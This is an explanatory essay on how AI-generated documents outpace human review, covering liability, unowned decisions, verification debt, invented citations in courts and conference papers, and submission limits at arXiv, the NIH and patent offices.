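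The company that measured engineers by merged pull requests is a good example. In *The Fabricated Front* (2026), a more general study based on workers' accounts of using AI, workers said that effort and attention became an issue mainly when something went wrong. When only 2% of letters contain errors, an employee who skips every check will usually have nothing to explain.

Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model an employer that can't write a contract for effort. AI makes good work easier, but it makes satisfactory work easier by more. Suppose a satisfactory report used to take an employee 60 units of effort and a good one 100, a difference of 40. With AI, the satisfactory report takes 5 and the good one 50. The difference is now 45, so the firm has to offer a larger reward to get good work. In the model, firms may respond by replacing well-paid, demanding jobs with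 badly paid, undemanding ones, even when the demanding jobs create more value overall.

Fahn and Li propose two ways to avoid this. Firms can redesign the work so that people specify what counts as correct before the AI starts, then use tests to check the result. Where nobody can write such a specification, firms can promote people for finding subtle errors or challenging plausible but wrong conclusions. Fahn and Li predict that firms that do neither will standardise jobs until the work is easy to measure. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion about rewards. In the model, paying workers in proportion to how thoroughly they verify makes checked use of AI more common and reduces the loss of quality, though the benefit varies with workers' abilities. This works only if the employer can observe the checking itself, because an employer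 who sees only clicks on "approve" will end up rewarding workers for clicking.

### Liability, insurance and paying for review

Governments and customers can give a firm reason to check more output by making its errors more expensive or its reviews cheaper. The table applies several remedies to the opening example.

| Arrangement | Cost of a review to the firm | What the review saves the firm | Does the firm review? |
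|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 40 | 16 | No |
| A tool makes checking cheaper | 10 | 16 | Yes |
| Firm pays a tenth of outsiders' losses | 40 | 30 | No |
| Firm pays half of outsiders' losses | 40 | 88 | Yes |
| Full liability, same insurance premium with or without review | 40 | 0 | No |
| Full liability, premium depends on review | 40 | 160 | Yes |
| Subsidy of 30 per review | 10 | 16 | Yes |

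*Liability* makes the firm pay for harm to others. As *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains, an organisation that may have to pay for an AI agent's mistakes has a reason to make sure the agent's work meets a reasonable standard. In the example, review becomes worthwhile once the firm has to pay just over a sixth of outsiders' losses. It may pay less than that if victims don't know an error harmed them, or if each loses too little to sue.

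The deterrent also depends on the law. According to *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on civil liability for AI in October 2025. Contracts can provide some of the missing deterrent. In the same month, according to Fahn and Li, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report that cited papers that didn't exist. A refund increases the firm's loss from an error, but only a client has a contract under which to demand one.

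Some people still submit unchecked work to courts despite the risk that a judge will catch them. ComplexDiscovery reports that a public database of court decisions involving AI-invented material had 2,022 entries on 7 September 2026. The count doesn't show how many more cases there would have been without the threat of penalties.

How much a firm checks also depends on the kind of liability it faces. If it must pay for every harmful error, it gains from review only if review prevents errors. If it can defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care, a log of approvals may be enough. The cheapest defence would then be a nominal review that catches nothing, unless courts ask how much time the reviewers had and what they found.

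Insurance can strengthen the effect of liability or remove it. With full liability, the expected loss is 200 on an unreviewed letter and 40 on a reviewed one. An insurer that could tell which letters were reviewed might charge premiums close to those amounts, so the firm would spend 40 on a review to save 160 in premiums. If the insurer charged the same premium either way, the firm would save nothing by reviewing. This is an example of *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays for the loss. The insurer could leave the firm to pay the first part of each loss, but that part would have to exceed 2,500 before reviewing saved the firm money.

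*AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) therefore recommends putting quality requirements in the insurance contract. The insurer must then tell substantive reviews from nominal ones, as the employer had to. Insurance also does little for outsiders unless the firm is liable to them, because an insurer that covers only the firm's own loss of 1,000 has no reason to prevent the 9,000 that falls on others. For the most advanced AI systems, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) prefers a narrow but deep requirement to insure over a broad and shallow one.

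Catalini and colleagues expect some firms to sell AI output with a promise to pay if it fails. These firms would have a direct interest in checking the output well, but they would also need enough capital to cover large losses. The researchers therefore warn that a few big companies could come to dominate the market.

*Paying for review* lowers its cost to the firm. In the example, a subsidy of just over 24 per review would be enough, and everyone together would gain 120 from each additional review. But the subsidy would also go to firms that already review and firms that only pretend to. Firms would find it harder to collect the money without reading anything if they were paid for each error found. Since a review finds an error 1.6% of the time, a payment of about 1,500 per error would provide the same 24 on average. Someone independent would need to confirm the errors, because otherwise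 the firm could earn money by planting them.

Paying reviewers for each error they find also pays them less as errors become rare. *Both eyes open* (2023) discusses a similar difficulty in a model of private regulators that monitor AI companies. A bounty for each unsafe company attracts good regulators while unsafe behaviour is common. The alternative is to pay every regulator and take the money back from those that miss wrongdoing. A reviewer paid this way would earn the same for a hundred sound letters as for a hundred bad ones, but would lose pay if a missed error was discovered. That would work poorly for errors that take years to appear, because the reviewer may have left by then.

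The remedies also have different effects once every reviewer is busy. Suppose each letter earns the firm 100 before the costs of errors and review. Without liability, an unreviewed letter still earns 80 after the firm's expected loss of 20, so the firm profits from sending more. A subsidy doesn't change that, because nobody is free to do the extra reviews. With full liability, an unreviewed letter loses the firm 100 on average, while a reviewed one earns 20, so the firm would send only as many letters as its reviewers can check.

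## How unchecked documents become decisions that no one owns

Making a firm pay for its errors settles who bears the loss, but doesn't identify who made the choice that caused it. Suppose a manager at a water company asks an AI tool for a policy on customers who fall behind with their bills. The draft includes a rule that customers lose their instalment plan after two missed payments. The manager never asked for two, but a policy of this kind needs some number, so the tool supplied one.

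The draft then goes to a team like the one in the earlier example, where five people review 200 documents a day and have about nine minutes for each. A reviewer sees that the draft is clear and polite, and approves it. The call centre copies the rule into its script, and a programmer builds it into the billing system. A year later somebody gives the AI tool the old policy to update, so the new version also says two. When a customer asks why it isn't three, the call centre refers to the policy, the manager refers to the approval, and the reviewer remembers checking the wording.

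Everyone behaved fairly reasonably. The manager expected the reviewer to question anything odd, the reviewer assumed the manager wanted the rule, and the programmer had no reason to doubt an approved policy. But nobody weighed two missed payments against three. The rule is an *unowned decision*, a decision in force that no identifiable person examined and accepted. Other rules in the same document may have an owner, for instance if the manager thought carefully about the paragraph on late fees.

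Organisations also inherited unexamined choices before AI, often from old templates. But a person who writes a number into a document either chose it or copied it, and a colleague can ask which. With generated text, there may be nobody to ask. The tool will produce a reason on request, but that reason may have played no part in the draft.

Much of the harm comes from approval, because it changes how other people treat the text. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) points out that a pass can decide whether a library's users see a generated summary and whether other services reuse it, even if the reviewer checked only a few of its claims. The same number of checks also gives weaker evidence about a longer document. A reviewer who checks five claims at random will miss a single false claim 75% of the time in a document with 20 claims, and 95% of the time in one with 100. Staff at a call centre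 that reuses the summary would see the same approval in both cases.

### Being liable and owning a decision

The water company is legally liable for its policy whoever wrote it. If the rule breaks consumer law, a regulator can fine the company without finding out where the number came from. But for someone to own the decision, they must have examined the choice and accepted it. That person can then explain it and recognise when the reason for it no longer holds. An owner can still be wrong, and several people can own a decision together, as when a committee discusses a rule and votes for it.

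A rule that nobody owns may work well for now but cause problems when circumstances change. If the company later moves from quarterly to monthly bills, two missed payments will mean two months' arrears instead of six. Someone who chose the number because six months seemed long enough would know to change it. If nobody chose it, the rule will probably stay until it causes visible harm. A customer with a good argument against the rule also has nobody to take it to, because the staff who apply the rule don't know what it was for.

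### When postponed checking becomes debt

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue in *Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary on the use of AI in research, that problems start when someone uses an unchecked contribution in a later claim or decision. They call the checking that still has to be done *verification debt*. A document waiting in a queue may be late, but nobody is relying on it yet. A speculative idea also creates no debt as long as everyone can see that it is speculative. If a researcher designs an experiment around it before checking it, the debt exists even if the idea turns out to be true.

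The five reviewers leave 162 documents a day unchecked, which is 40,500 over 250 working days. These documents are a backlog if the firm holds them back, but they become verification debt if it releases them and people rely on them. Checking all 40,500 at 47 minutes each would take the whole team more than four years, even if it did no new work.

Late checking is also likely to take longer per document. According to Celik and Al-Hashimi, sources and assumptions become harder to reconstruct, and an error does more damage with every later step that depends on it. They give no figures. As an illustration, suppose that 5% of documents contain an error and that correcting one before release takes half an hour. Corrections then add an average of 1.5 minutes per document, so a prompt review takes 48.5 minutes.

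A year later, the reviewer needs perhaps ten extra minutes per document to find out which sources the drafter used. Suppose also that each document has fed into two others, each of those into two more, and each of those into another two, making 14 in all. If it takes 15 minutes to check whether an error has spread to each one, correcting that error now takes four hours in total. Averaged over all documents, that is 12 minutes each, so a late review takes 69 minutes, 42% longer than a prompt one. For 40,500 documents, the difference is nearly 14,000 hours. This leaves out any harm done in the meantime, such as customers wrongly losing their instalment plans.

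The comparison with debt is imperfect because some unchecked documents, such as a letter about last March's meeting, may never need checking. Celik and Al-Hashimi also accept that research would stop if people had to verify everything. They propose *decision gates*, points at which an accountable person must either confirm that the important claims have passed a check or explicitly accept the remaining debt. To find those claims, researchers would keep a map of the project's questions, claims, sources, assumptions, tests and outcomes. It would show who or what proposed each item, who checked it and which conclusions depend on it. If a test refuted an assumption, the team could see which conclusions to reopen.

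At the water company, such a map could have stopped the programmer from building an unchecked rule into the billing system. But the map would need upkeep. Although software could draft it, Celik and Al-Hashimi want human experts to correct it and decide what counts as verified, which would add to the work of the same overloaded people.

Labels can prevent debt too. Celik and Al-Hashimi discuss OpenAI's release of more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts at different stages of verification, some of which later needed revision or withdrawal. By their definition, a manuscript that everyone knows is unchecked creates no debt until a mathematician uses its result in a new proof. But the label has to stay attached to the result. The water company's approval instead made an unexamined rule look checked.

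### A research sprint with little time to evaluate

Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, observed how people can begin to give up ownership of decisions within a single working session. The two Microsoft researchers gave three teams of four applied AI researchers 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper, with strict time limits for each stage from finding an idea to writing up. The teams could use Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot as they liked, and a silent observer sat with each team to log what happened to the AI's contributions. In the first ten minutes, participants left the choice of research question to Claude without discussing whether they should.

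The observers logged 33 exchanges with AI. The teams accepted one result, modified five and rejected none. For the remaining 27, the observers recorded no outcome. The teams may not have evaluated those results, but someone may also have evaluated them privately, or the observer may have been too busy to record the evaluation. Sankaran and Banerjee therefore don't treat the missing outcomes as proof that the teams used unevaluated output. The log also has fewer than three exchanges per participant, so it probably missed some.

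All three teams said they had too much material to absorb, and one wrote that there was "no time to consume AI generated results and make knowledgeable decisions". Two teams admitted they had kept going at the expense of quality. In one team, Claude drafted a summary of the hypotheses with so many unexplained acronyms that other members struggled to understand it. Another team decided after about half an hour to design its experiment without AI.

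The teams said they had too little time to evaluate, which doesn't show that they were unable to. No team worked without AI, and 100 minutes is very short for an empirical paper, so the deadline alone might have produced the same complaints. Sankaran and Banerjee also let an automated system work on the same problem for the rest of the session, and it produced a complete draft with no human evaluation. Nobody scored the quality of that draft or of the teams' papers. The study helps explain how choices that no one owns arise, but it can't show how common they are or how much AI adds to the problem.

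### Signing faster than anyone could read

People were approving documents without examining them before generative AI. During the American foreclosure crisis, lenders seeking to repossess a home often had to give the court a sworn statement from someone with personal knowledge of the loan. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. Even if he did nothing else for 21 eight-hour days a month, he had about a minute for each. The practice became known as *robo-signing*. Many of the borrowers probably owed the money, but courts that relied on these statements were trusting an examination that could hardly have taken place.

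Cigna, an American health insurer, faces a similar accusation. It uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check whether claims meet certain requirements. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. That would be about 100 hours of doctors' time. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit that followed allege that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), ProPublica and the plaintiffs' lawyers concluded that doctors must have confirmed the system's decisions in bulk. If so, 1.2 seconds is an average over each batch, and a doctor may not have looked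 at some claims at all.

Cigna disputes this account. In InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company describes PxDx as a simple, industry-standard process that speeds up payment for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments and is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". In its motion to dismiss the case, Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how the process works and when the company uses it.

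Whether PxDx counts as AI has little bearing on whether a doctor examined each claim. A better defence would be that a rule can have an owner even when nobody examines each use of it. If a physician carefully decided which diagnoses justify a particular test, that physician owns the rule, and a computer can apply it 300,000 times. This works for ordinary cases but works badly when a patient has a good, unusual reason for the test, because somebody has to open the file to find it. The plaintiffs also argue that the law requires an individual review. If they are right, owning the rule would not be enough.

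As of late August 2026, no court had decided who was right. In March 2025 the judge, deciding only whether the claims were plausible, let part of the lawsuit proceed. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had improperly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reports that he also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, the algorithm had not evaluated their cases.

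The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) records that another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs. On 24 August, both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the plaintiffs file their main argument for treating the case as a class action by 29 October. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

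### Invented cases in court orders

A judge's order is perhaps the clearest example of a document that somebody is supposed to take responsibility for. But judges in many American state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft their orders, as the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) explains. The judge then becomes the reviewer of a text that one side wrote.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals reviewed a trial court order that relied on two cases that do not exist. A husband had obtained a divorce after giving notice by publication, a method for people whose address is unknown. His wife, who had moved to Texas, asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The court refused in an order that appeared to be the work of the husband's lawyer, who had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. When the wife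 pointed out the nonexistent cases on appeal, the lawyer ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were invented or irrelevant.

The appeal court suspected generative AI but made no finding about "who (or what)" had put the invented cases into the order. It cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could. The trial judge had held a hearing and may have reached the conclusion independently, so the judge may have owned the decision even though part of the reasoning had no owner. The wife still had to appeal before anybody examined that reasoning.

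The same thing happened in a murder case less than a year later. In *Payne v. State*, Land (2026), writing for Georgia's Supreme Court, describes a prosecutor who used AI to draft briefs and a proposed order denying a new trial to a woman serving life in prison. The order the trial court issued contained nine citations that either did not exist or did not support the point. When the justices asked whether these had been in her version, the prosecutor said she didn't believe so and that the order "was revised". She later acknowledged that she had used AI for the proposed order and had not checked its citations.

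Law & Crime, a legal news site, reports that the prosecution's draft ran to 37 pages and the final order to 33. Somebody therefore seems to have edited the draft without removing the false citations. Changes to a draft don't prove that anyone reviewed its substance, because a person can shorten a text without checking what it relies on.

### Invented references in published papers

Scientific papers have several named authors and usually several reviewers, yet invented references get past all of them. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (*Phantom References*, 2026) checked the bibliographies of papers accepted by four leading computer-science conferences. They counted a reference as invented only if the work did not exist or its list of authors was substantially wrong, and ignored minor errors such as a wrong year. Usually fewer than 1% of references failed this check, but a paper can have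 dozens of references. In 2025, about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, had at least two likely invented references. Some award-winning papers also had likely invented references.

Other counts are lower. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analysed results from GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools. GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found 100 invented references in 53 of them (about 1%), and its staff confirmed each case by hand. *GhostCite* (2026) also found invalid or invented citations in about 1% of papers, but it covered 2020 to 2025, and most of those years came before the recent rise. The fivefold gap for NeurIPS is harder to explain. The teams may have defined invented references differently or confirmed their results in different ways. Even by the lower count, 53 papers with invented references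 each passed three to five reviewers.

The counts cover mainly accepted papers, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of invented references reviewers catch. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which found nearly 300 affected papers at language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, suggests that heavy workloads may leave reviewers too little time to check citations. Reviewers may also think that checking citations isn't their job. In *GhostCite*'s survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 44.4% chose to do nothing about a suspicious reference. An invented reference can therefore spread from one paper to the next, with each author assuming that the previous one had seen the work.

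Most of these references probably do little harm, because the sentences they support may well be true. Late checking usually costs more, but finding these errors late does not. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference for about four cents a paper. Correcting the published papers, and any that copied from them, would take longer.

### Moral crumple zones and the responsibility gap

When a document like these causes harm, the organisation can usually name the person who approved it. If that person had no real control, they are what Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, like the destroyer's captain. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

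The reviewer at the water company fits this description. If the two-payment rule caused a scandal, the company could produce the approval and discipline the reviewer, even though nine minutes was not enough time to question every rule. Naito notes that approvals continue as before in an overloaded institution, so the reviewer's record would look like everyone else's until something went wrong.

The crumple zone idea doesn't excuse everyone whose name is on a bad document. The prosecutor in *Payne* chose to use the tool and could have looked up the cases herself, so she had the control that a person in a crumple zone lacks. If the allegations are true, a Cigna doctor would be somewhere in between, because the doctor had the authority to refuse a batch of denials but may have had too little time to examine it.

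In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that some actions of machines that learn are nobody's responsibility. In his view, people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, and the makers and operators of these machines can't fully predict what the machines will do. Blaming operators for actions they couldn't foresee or control would be unjust, and the machine can't take responsibility either.

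One objection is that whoever chose to use an unpredictable machine can answer for that risk. The objection is stronger for documents than for a machine that acts by itself, because a person can read a draft before it takes effect. Nobody could have predicted that the tool would write "two missed payments", but anyone with enough time could have seen it in the draft. The gap in responsibility at the water company exists because nobody read the draft.

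When output exceeds review capacity, though, nobody can close the gap for every document. Responsibility then moves towards whoever decided how much to release. A manager who knowingly accepts that 162 documents a day will go out unread owns that decision and can fairly be blamed for its results, but still can't explain why customers lose their instalment plan after two missed payments. Similarly, someone who accepts verification debt at one of Celik and Al-Hashimi's decision gates owns the risk, but nobody owns the choices inside the documents.

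### Is a signature enough?

A firm could argue that signing a document is enough to own it, however long the signer spent reading, because anyone who signs knows what signing means and can refuse. This argument has some merit, because people who must answer for a document have a reason to read it, and customers have someone to complain to. Large organisations also depend on delegation. A minister who signs a letter on the advice of an official who studied the case has not read the file, but the letter has an owner because the minister can name the official.

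The justices in *Payne* disagreed about a case of this kind. The elected District Attorney's name was on her assistant's briefs, and the majority admonished her office. Justice LaGrua, joined by one colleague, accepted that the District Attorney was ultimately responsible for her staff but objected to the admonishment. She argued that the District Attorney had to be able to trust her staff, and had already apologised and disciplined the assistant. The majority answered that it had not admonished the District Attorney personally.

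Both opinions concern who should answer for the briefs, but neither identifies an owner for the citations, because the District Attorney could only point to an assistant who hadn't checked them either. A delegated decision still has an owner when the chain of approvals leads to someone who examined the choice, but in *Payne* the chain led to a program's unverified output.

Courts treat a signature as good but not conclusive evidence that the signer owns the decision. In *Shahid* there was no transcript of the hearing, so an appeal court would normally have presumed that the trial judge followed the law. The wife overcame that presumption by showing that both cases cited in the order were invented. Presuming that people have examined what they sign saves a lot of time and is usually safe if most of them have. It becomes less safe as more people approve documents without reading them, and the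 people harmed by the decisions then have to find the mistakes.

The argument from incentives also assumes that the signer has enough time to check the document. The threat of punishment may persuade a reviewer with 47 minutes to check carefully, but it can't give more time to a reviewer who has only nine. That reviewer can refuse to sign or can sign without checking, and if they would lose their job for refusing, their signature is very weak evidence of the document's quality.

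Georgia's Supreme Court required the trial court to issue a new order and barred the lawyers on both sides from preparing it. The judge, who is answerable for the reasons, will then have to work through them or have the court's own staff do so. This is slow, and a firm that releases 200 documents a day could not do it for all of them. It could more easily record who examined each important choice, leaving the entry blank if nobody did.

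## Limiting how much may be submitted for review

An organisation that can't check everything it receives can accept less. An *intake limit* is a cap on how much people may submit, or how much the organisation admits to review, in a given period. The five reviewers in the earlier example can properly check at most 38 documents a day and should plan for about 31, so their firm could send them no more than 31. If ten colleagues generate the documents, each could submit about three a day.

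A manager can impose that rule at once because the documents come from the firm's own staff. Archives, research funders and patent offices receive work from outsiders whose output they don't control, so they have to decide whose submissions to limit and by what measure.

### Limits on each person

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has accepted no more than two papers a month from each submitter. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement, calls the limit a "stopgap" while the archive improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Moderators once needed to limit only the few people who submitted unusually often. But monthly submissions almost doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's submissions also generated nearly 9,000 support tickets.

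Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts the number of volunteer moderators at arXiv at 150 to 300. Each would have had about 135 to 270 papers to screen that month. Moderators don't review papers in depth, but some papers take much longer to screen than others. Sigurðsson of arXiv told CERN Courier that the number of submissions held for a closer look had risen even faster than the rejection rate. According to The Insider (2026), Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors who submit many poor papers.

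Rejected papers count towards the limit, since a moderator has had to look at them. But a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, so ten co-authors who took turns uploading could post 20 papers a month. The cosmologist Peter Coles, who blogs as telescoper (2026), expects large collaborations to get round the limit this way.

Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received another record of 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the limit. October is a day longer than September, so the daily average rose by only about 1%. That is slow for an archive whose September intake had grown by 51% in a year, from the 26,646 papers that RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* gives for September 2025. The limit may have slowed the growth, but one month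 is too little to tell. The moderators may also have had less work than the total suggests, if the limit kept out the papers that took longest to review.

A limit on submissions per person doesn't limit the total, because the number of submitters can grow. Suppose 900 people submit one paper each, 80 submit two and 20 submit ten, which makes 1,260 papers. A limit of two per person cuts this to 1,100, but a 15% increase in submitters would bring the total back to about 1,260. arXiv had already made it harder for new people to submit. Since January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, whereas a university email address used to be enough (Library Learning Space, 2026).

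The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, introduced a similar limit a year earlier. NIH (2025) announced that it would accept at most six applications per principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) in a calendar year, starting with those due on 25 September 2025. It had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. The limit covers renewals and resubmissions as well as new proposals, but not conference grants or training grants. It also applies to scientists who lead a project jointly, so they can't avoid it as easily as arXiv's co-authors can.

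The NIH expected the limit to affect relatively few people. The limit therefore protects reviewers from someone who sends 40 applications but does little about a general rise from, say, one application per scientist to two. There seem to be no published figures on how the limit has affected the total number of applications or the quality of review.

Some people restrained by these limits will have good reasons for submitting a lot. Prolific arXiv authors told Times Higher Education that their output could be explained. A scientist who runs a large laboratory may have seven sound proposals, and a revised version of a rejected application counts as another of the six applications the NIH allows each year. According to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132*, an application counts towards the year in which the NIH's advisory council is due to consider it, so one sent in the autumn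 can count towards the following year's limit.

### Refusing a category

An archive can also reduce its intake by refusing a whole kind of submission. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced in *Attention Authors* that it would accept review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers only after they had passed peer review at a journal or conference. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that generative AI had made papers without new results "fast and easy to write". According to the announcement, as quoted by 404 Media, many of the review articles were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

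The Decoder notes that even before the rule, arXiv had never officially accepted these papers, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. Without that discretion, moderators no longer have to judge the merit of each survey, though they still have to decide whether a paper is a survey.

The archive's total intake kept growing over the following year, presumably mostly because of ordinary research papers, which the rule didn't cover. It is hard to say how much time the rule saved without a count of the surveys it kept out. The rule also moved some of the work to journals and conferences, which must now review a survey before arXiv will take it. Their reviewers are short of time too, and good surveys reach readers later as a result.

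From November 2025, SocArXiv, an archive for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for around three months to relieve its moderators and gain time to write a policy, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). Moderators can recognise a paper's topic quickly, but topic is a poor guide to quality, so a pause like this also excludes careful work. SocArXiv still accepted some empirical research on AI in society, but its moderators had to spend time considering each case.

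It is harder to exclude work based on how it was written. The NIH also refuses applications substantially developed by AI, and UCSF requires its investigators to certify that theirs comply (*NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*). Naito doubts that institutions can check such statements, citing research in which widely used detectors wrongly labelled more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. An institution that relied on these detectors could exclude foreign applicants and miss anyone who had learned to disguise generated text.

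### Charging by size

Limits on the number of submissions treat them all alike, although one may take far longer to review than another. Naito compares a ten-page patent application with three claims (numbered statements of what the patent would protect) to a 120-page application with fifty. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth, so the larger application would incur charges for 35 claims and 85 pages, and the smaller one would incur none. Japan's office charges 138,000 yen for an examination plus 4,000 yen per claim, so fifty claims cost 338,000 yen, a little over twice the 150,000 yen for three.

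Charging by the number of claims makes sense. A study of more than 200,000 European applications, which Naito cites, found that extra claims lengthened the examination whatever its outcome. But such fees may reduce the number of claims without giving examiners much less to examine. After the European office introduced its fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants made fewer claims while keeping the same breadth of protection. In the United States, where the fees fall mainly on claims, the descriptions of inventions have been getting longer for two decades. Some patent advisers recommend merging several claims into one.

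Fees also affect applicants unequally, because an amount that a large company would hardly notice could stop a lone inventor from applying. An institution can exempt small applicants, but then it has to prevent large ones from filing through them.

The US Patent Office tried a firmer limit in 2007, with a rule that entitled applicants to no more than 25 claims, of which five could be independent (not building on another claim). Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office rescinded it in 2009. arXiv could apply its limit the day it was announced, but public bodies that decide on legal rights have less freedom to set such limits. Naito points out that international trade rules forbid unwarranted delays in granting patents, and that a limit on lawsuits per person would be far harder to justify than a limit on papers, because access to a court is a right. Courts still restrict the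 length of some documents, and in California a person with a record of abusive lawsuits may need a judge's permission to file another without a lawyer.

### Limiting unfinished work

A limit on *work in progress* caps how many items may be open at once. Since 2024, arXiv has allowed each submitter no more than three papers under review at a time.

Suppose the firm with five reviewers allows at most 76 documents to be waiting or under review at once. If the reviewers finish 38 a day, Little's law gives an average time to completion of 76/38, or two days. When the limit is reached, nobody can submit another document until a reviewer finishes one. The colleagues who could generate 200 a day have to slow down to 38, which leaves them time to check their own drafts. If they are qualified, they can also help review the queue, as the programmers in Chen and Stratton's data seem to have done.

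Some software projects that accept code from the public have had to limit submissions. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher reports that one of them, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 open pull requests. When a queue gets that long, much of the code becomes too outdated to merge, and the people who wrote it may have lost interest. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't yet trust. This keeps the queue short, but it also means that a newcomer's fix for a serious bug is closed before anyone reads it.

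Nobody seems to have tested limits on work in progress with AI-generated work, so the case for them rests on queueing theory and the experience of people like Ronacher. Staff could defeat the limit without meaning to. If they keep finished drafts in their own folders until a place opens, the official delay stays at two days while the real one grows. If they combine three changes into one pull request, the limit counts it as one change, but the reviewer still has to check all three.

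### A score based on countable features

Limiting the number of submissions encourages people to make each one larger, while charging by size encourages them to split their work. Splitting is already common at arXiv, where moderators see more and more single studies divided into several papers, according to IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026).

Naito's proposal, Flow-by-Flow, limits both the number and the size of submissions. Naito intends it for institutions that accept submissions from anyone, where errors can do serious harm and no mechanical check can establish whether a submission is correct. It doesn't judge content on entry, because an AI judge would make errors and a human judge would use up the reviewing time the limit is meant to protect.

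The first part is a score that estimates how much work a submission will cause. For each countable feature i, such as pages or claims, the institution divides the submission's count by the median count in a set of past submissions. If the result is xᵢ, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature, the score is

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × … × max(1, xₙ)^wₙ.

Suppose the median patent application has 15 claims, 40 pages and 20 cited references, and all the weights are 1. An application with 30 claims, 80 pages and 40 references has twice the median of each, so it scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Another application has 150 claims, ten times the median, but only 8 pages and 4 references, each a fifth of the median. The formula raises any ratio below 1 to 1, so this application scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10. Without that floor it would score 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and applicants could offset a large number of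 claims by keeping the description short.

Naito multiplies the features because an increase in one can increase the work that another creates. An examiner who compares every claim with every reference must make four times as many comparisons if both numbers double. The work doesn't grow this way in other kinds of review. In the earlier example, a document took 17 minutes to read and 30 minutes to check, so one with twice as many words and claims would take twice as long. With weights of 1, however, it would score 4, and weights of one half would lower the score to 2. Naito suggests estimating the weights from recorded review times, and adding the features instead if that predicts the times better. No institution has yet tested a score of this kind against real reviews.

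The medians should come from a period before generative AI was common. If the institution updated them every year, submissions could all grow longer and each would still look normal.

People will also learn to game the score. A language model can already shorten a patent description to fifteen pages while trying to preserve its scope, but the result might be denser and take the examiner just as long to understand. Scoring several features makes gaming harder, because an applicant who submits fewer claims may need to explain each one at greater length. Naito still expects that applicants will eventually keep every count low.

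### What a cap on review time guarantees

The second part of the proposal caps the total time reviewers spend in each period at K, for example 100 hours a week for a whole department. A limit on each reviewer's workload is a separate measure. Work they don't finish waits until the next week. If the score underestimates how long a submission takes to review, reviewers complete fewer submissions that week but still work no more than 100 hours.

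Naito then works out what happens to the backlog. Let Q be the hours of review still waiting at the start of a week and A the hours that newly admitted submissions need. The backlog at the start of the next week is

max(0, Q + A − K).

If a department with no backlog admits 130 hours of work in the first week, 90 in the second and 80 in the third, the backlog is 30 hours, then 20, then zero. Quieter weeks can clear the backlog left by a busy one. In general, if the work admitted over every run of consecutive weeks exceeds the combined cap for those weeks by at most B hours, the backlog can't rise more than B hours above its starting level.

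If the department admits 120 hours of work every week and its reviewers can check only 100, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week. After a year it is 1,040 hours, and a new submission waits more than ten weeks. The cap still protects the reviewers from working more than 100 hours a week, but the delay will keep growing until the department admits no more than they can check. If demand starts at 100 hours a week and grows by 30% a year, the department can admit only 27% of it after five years and 7% after ten.

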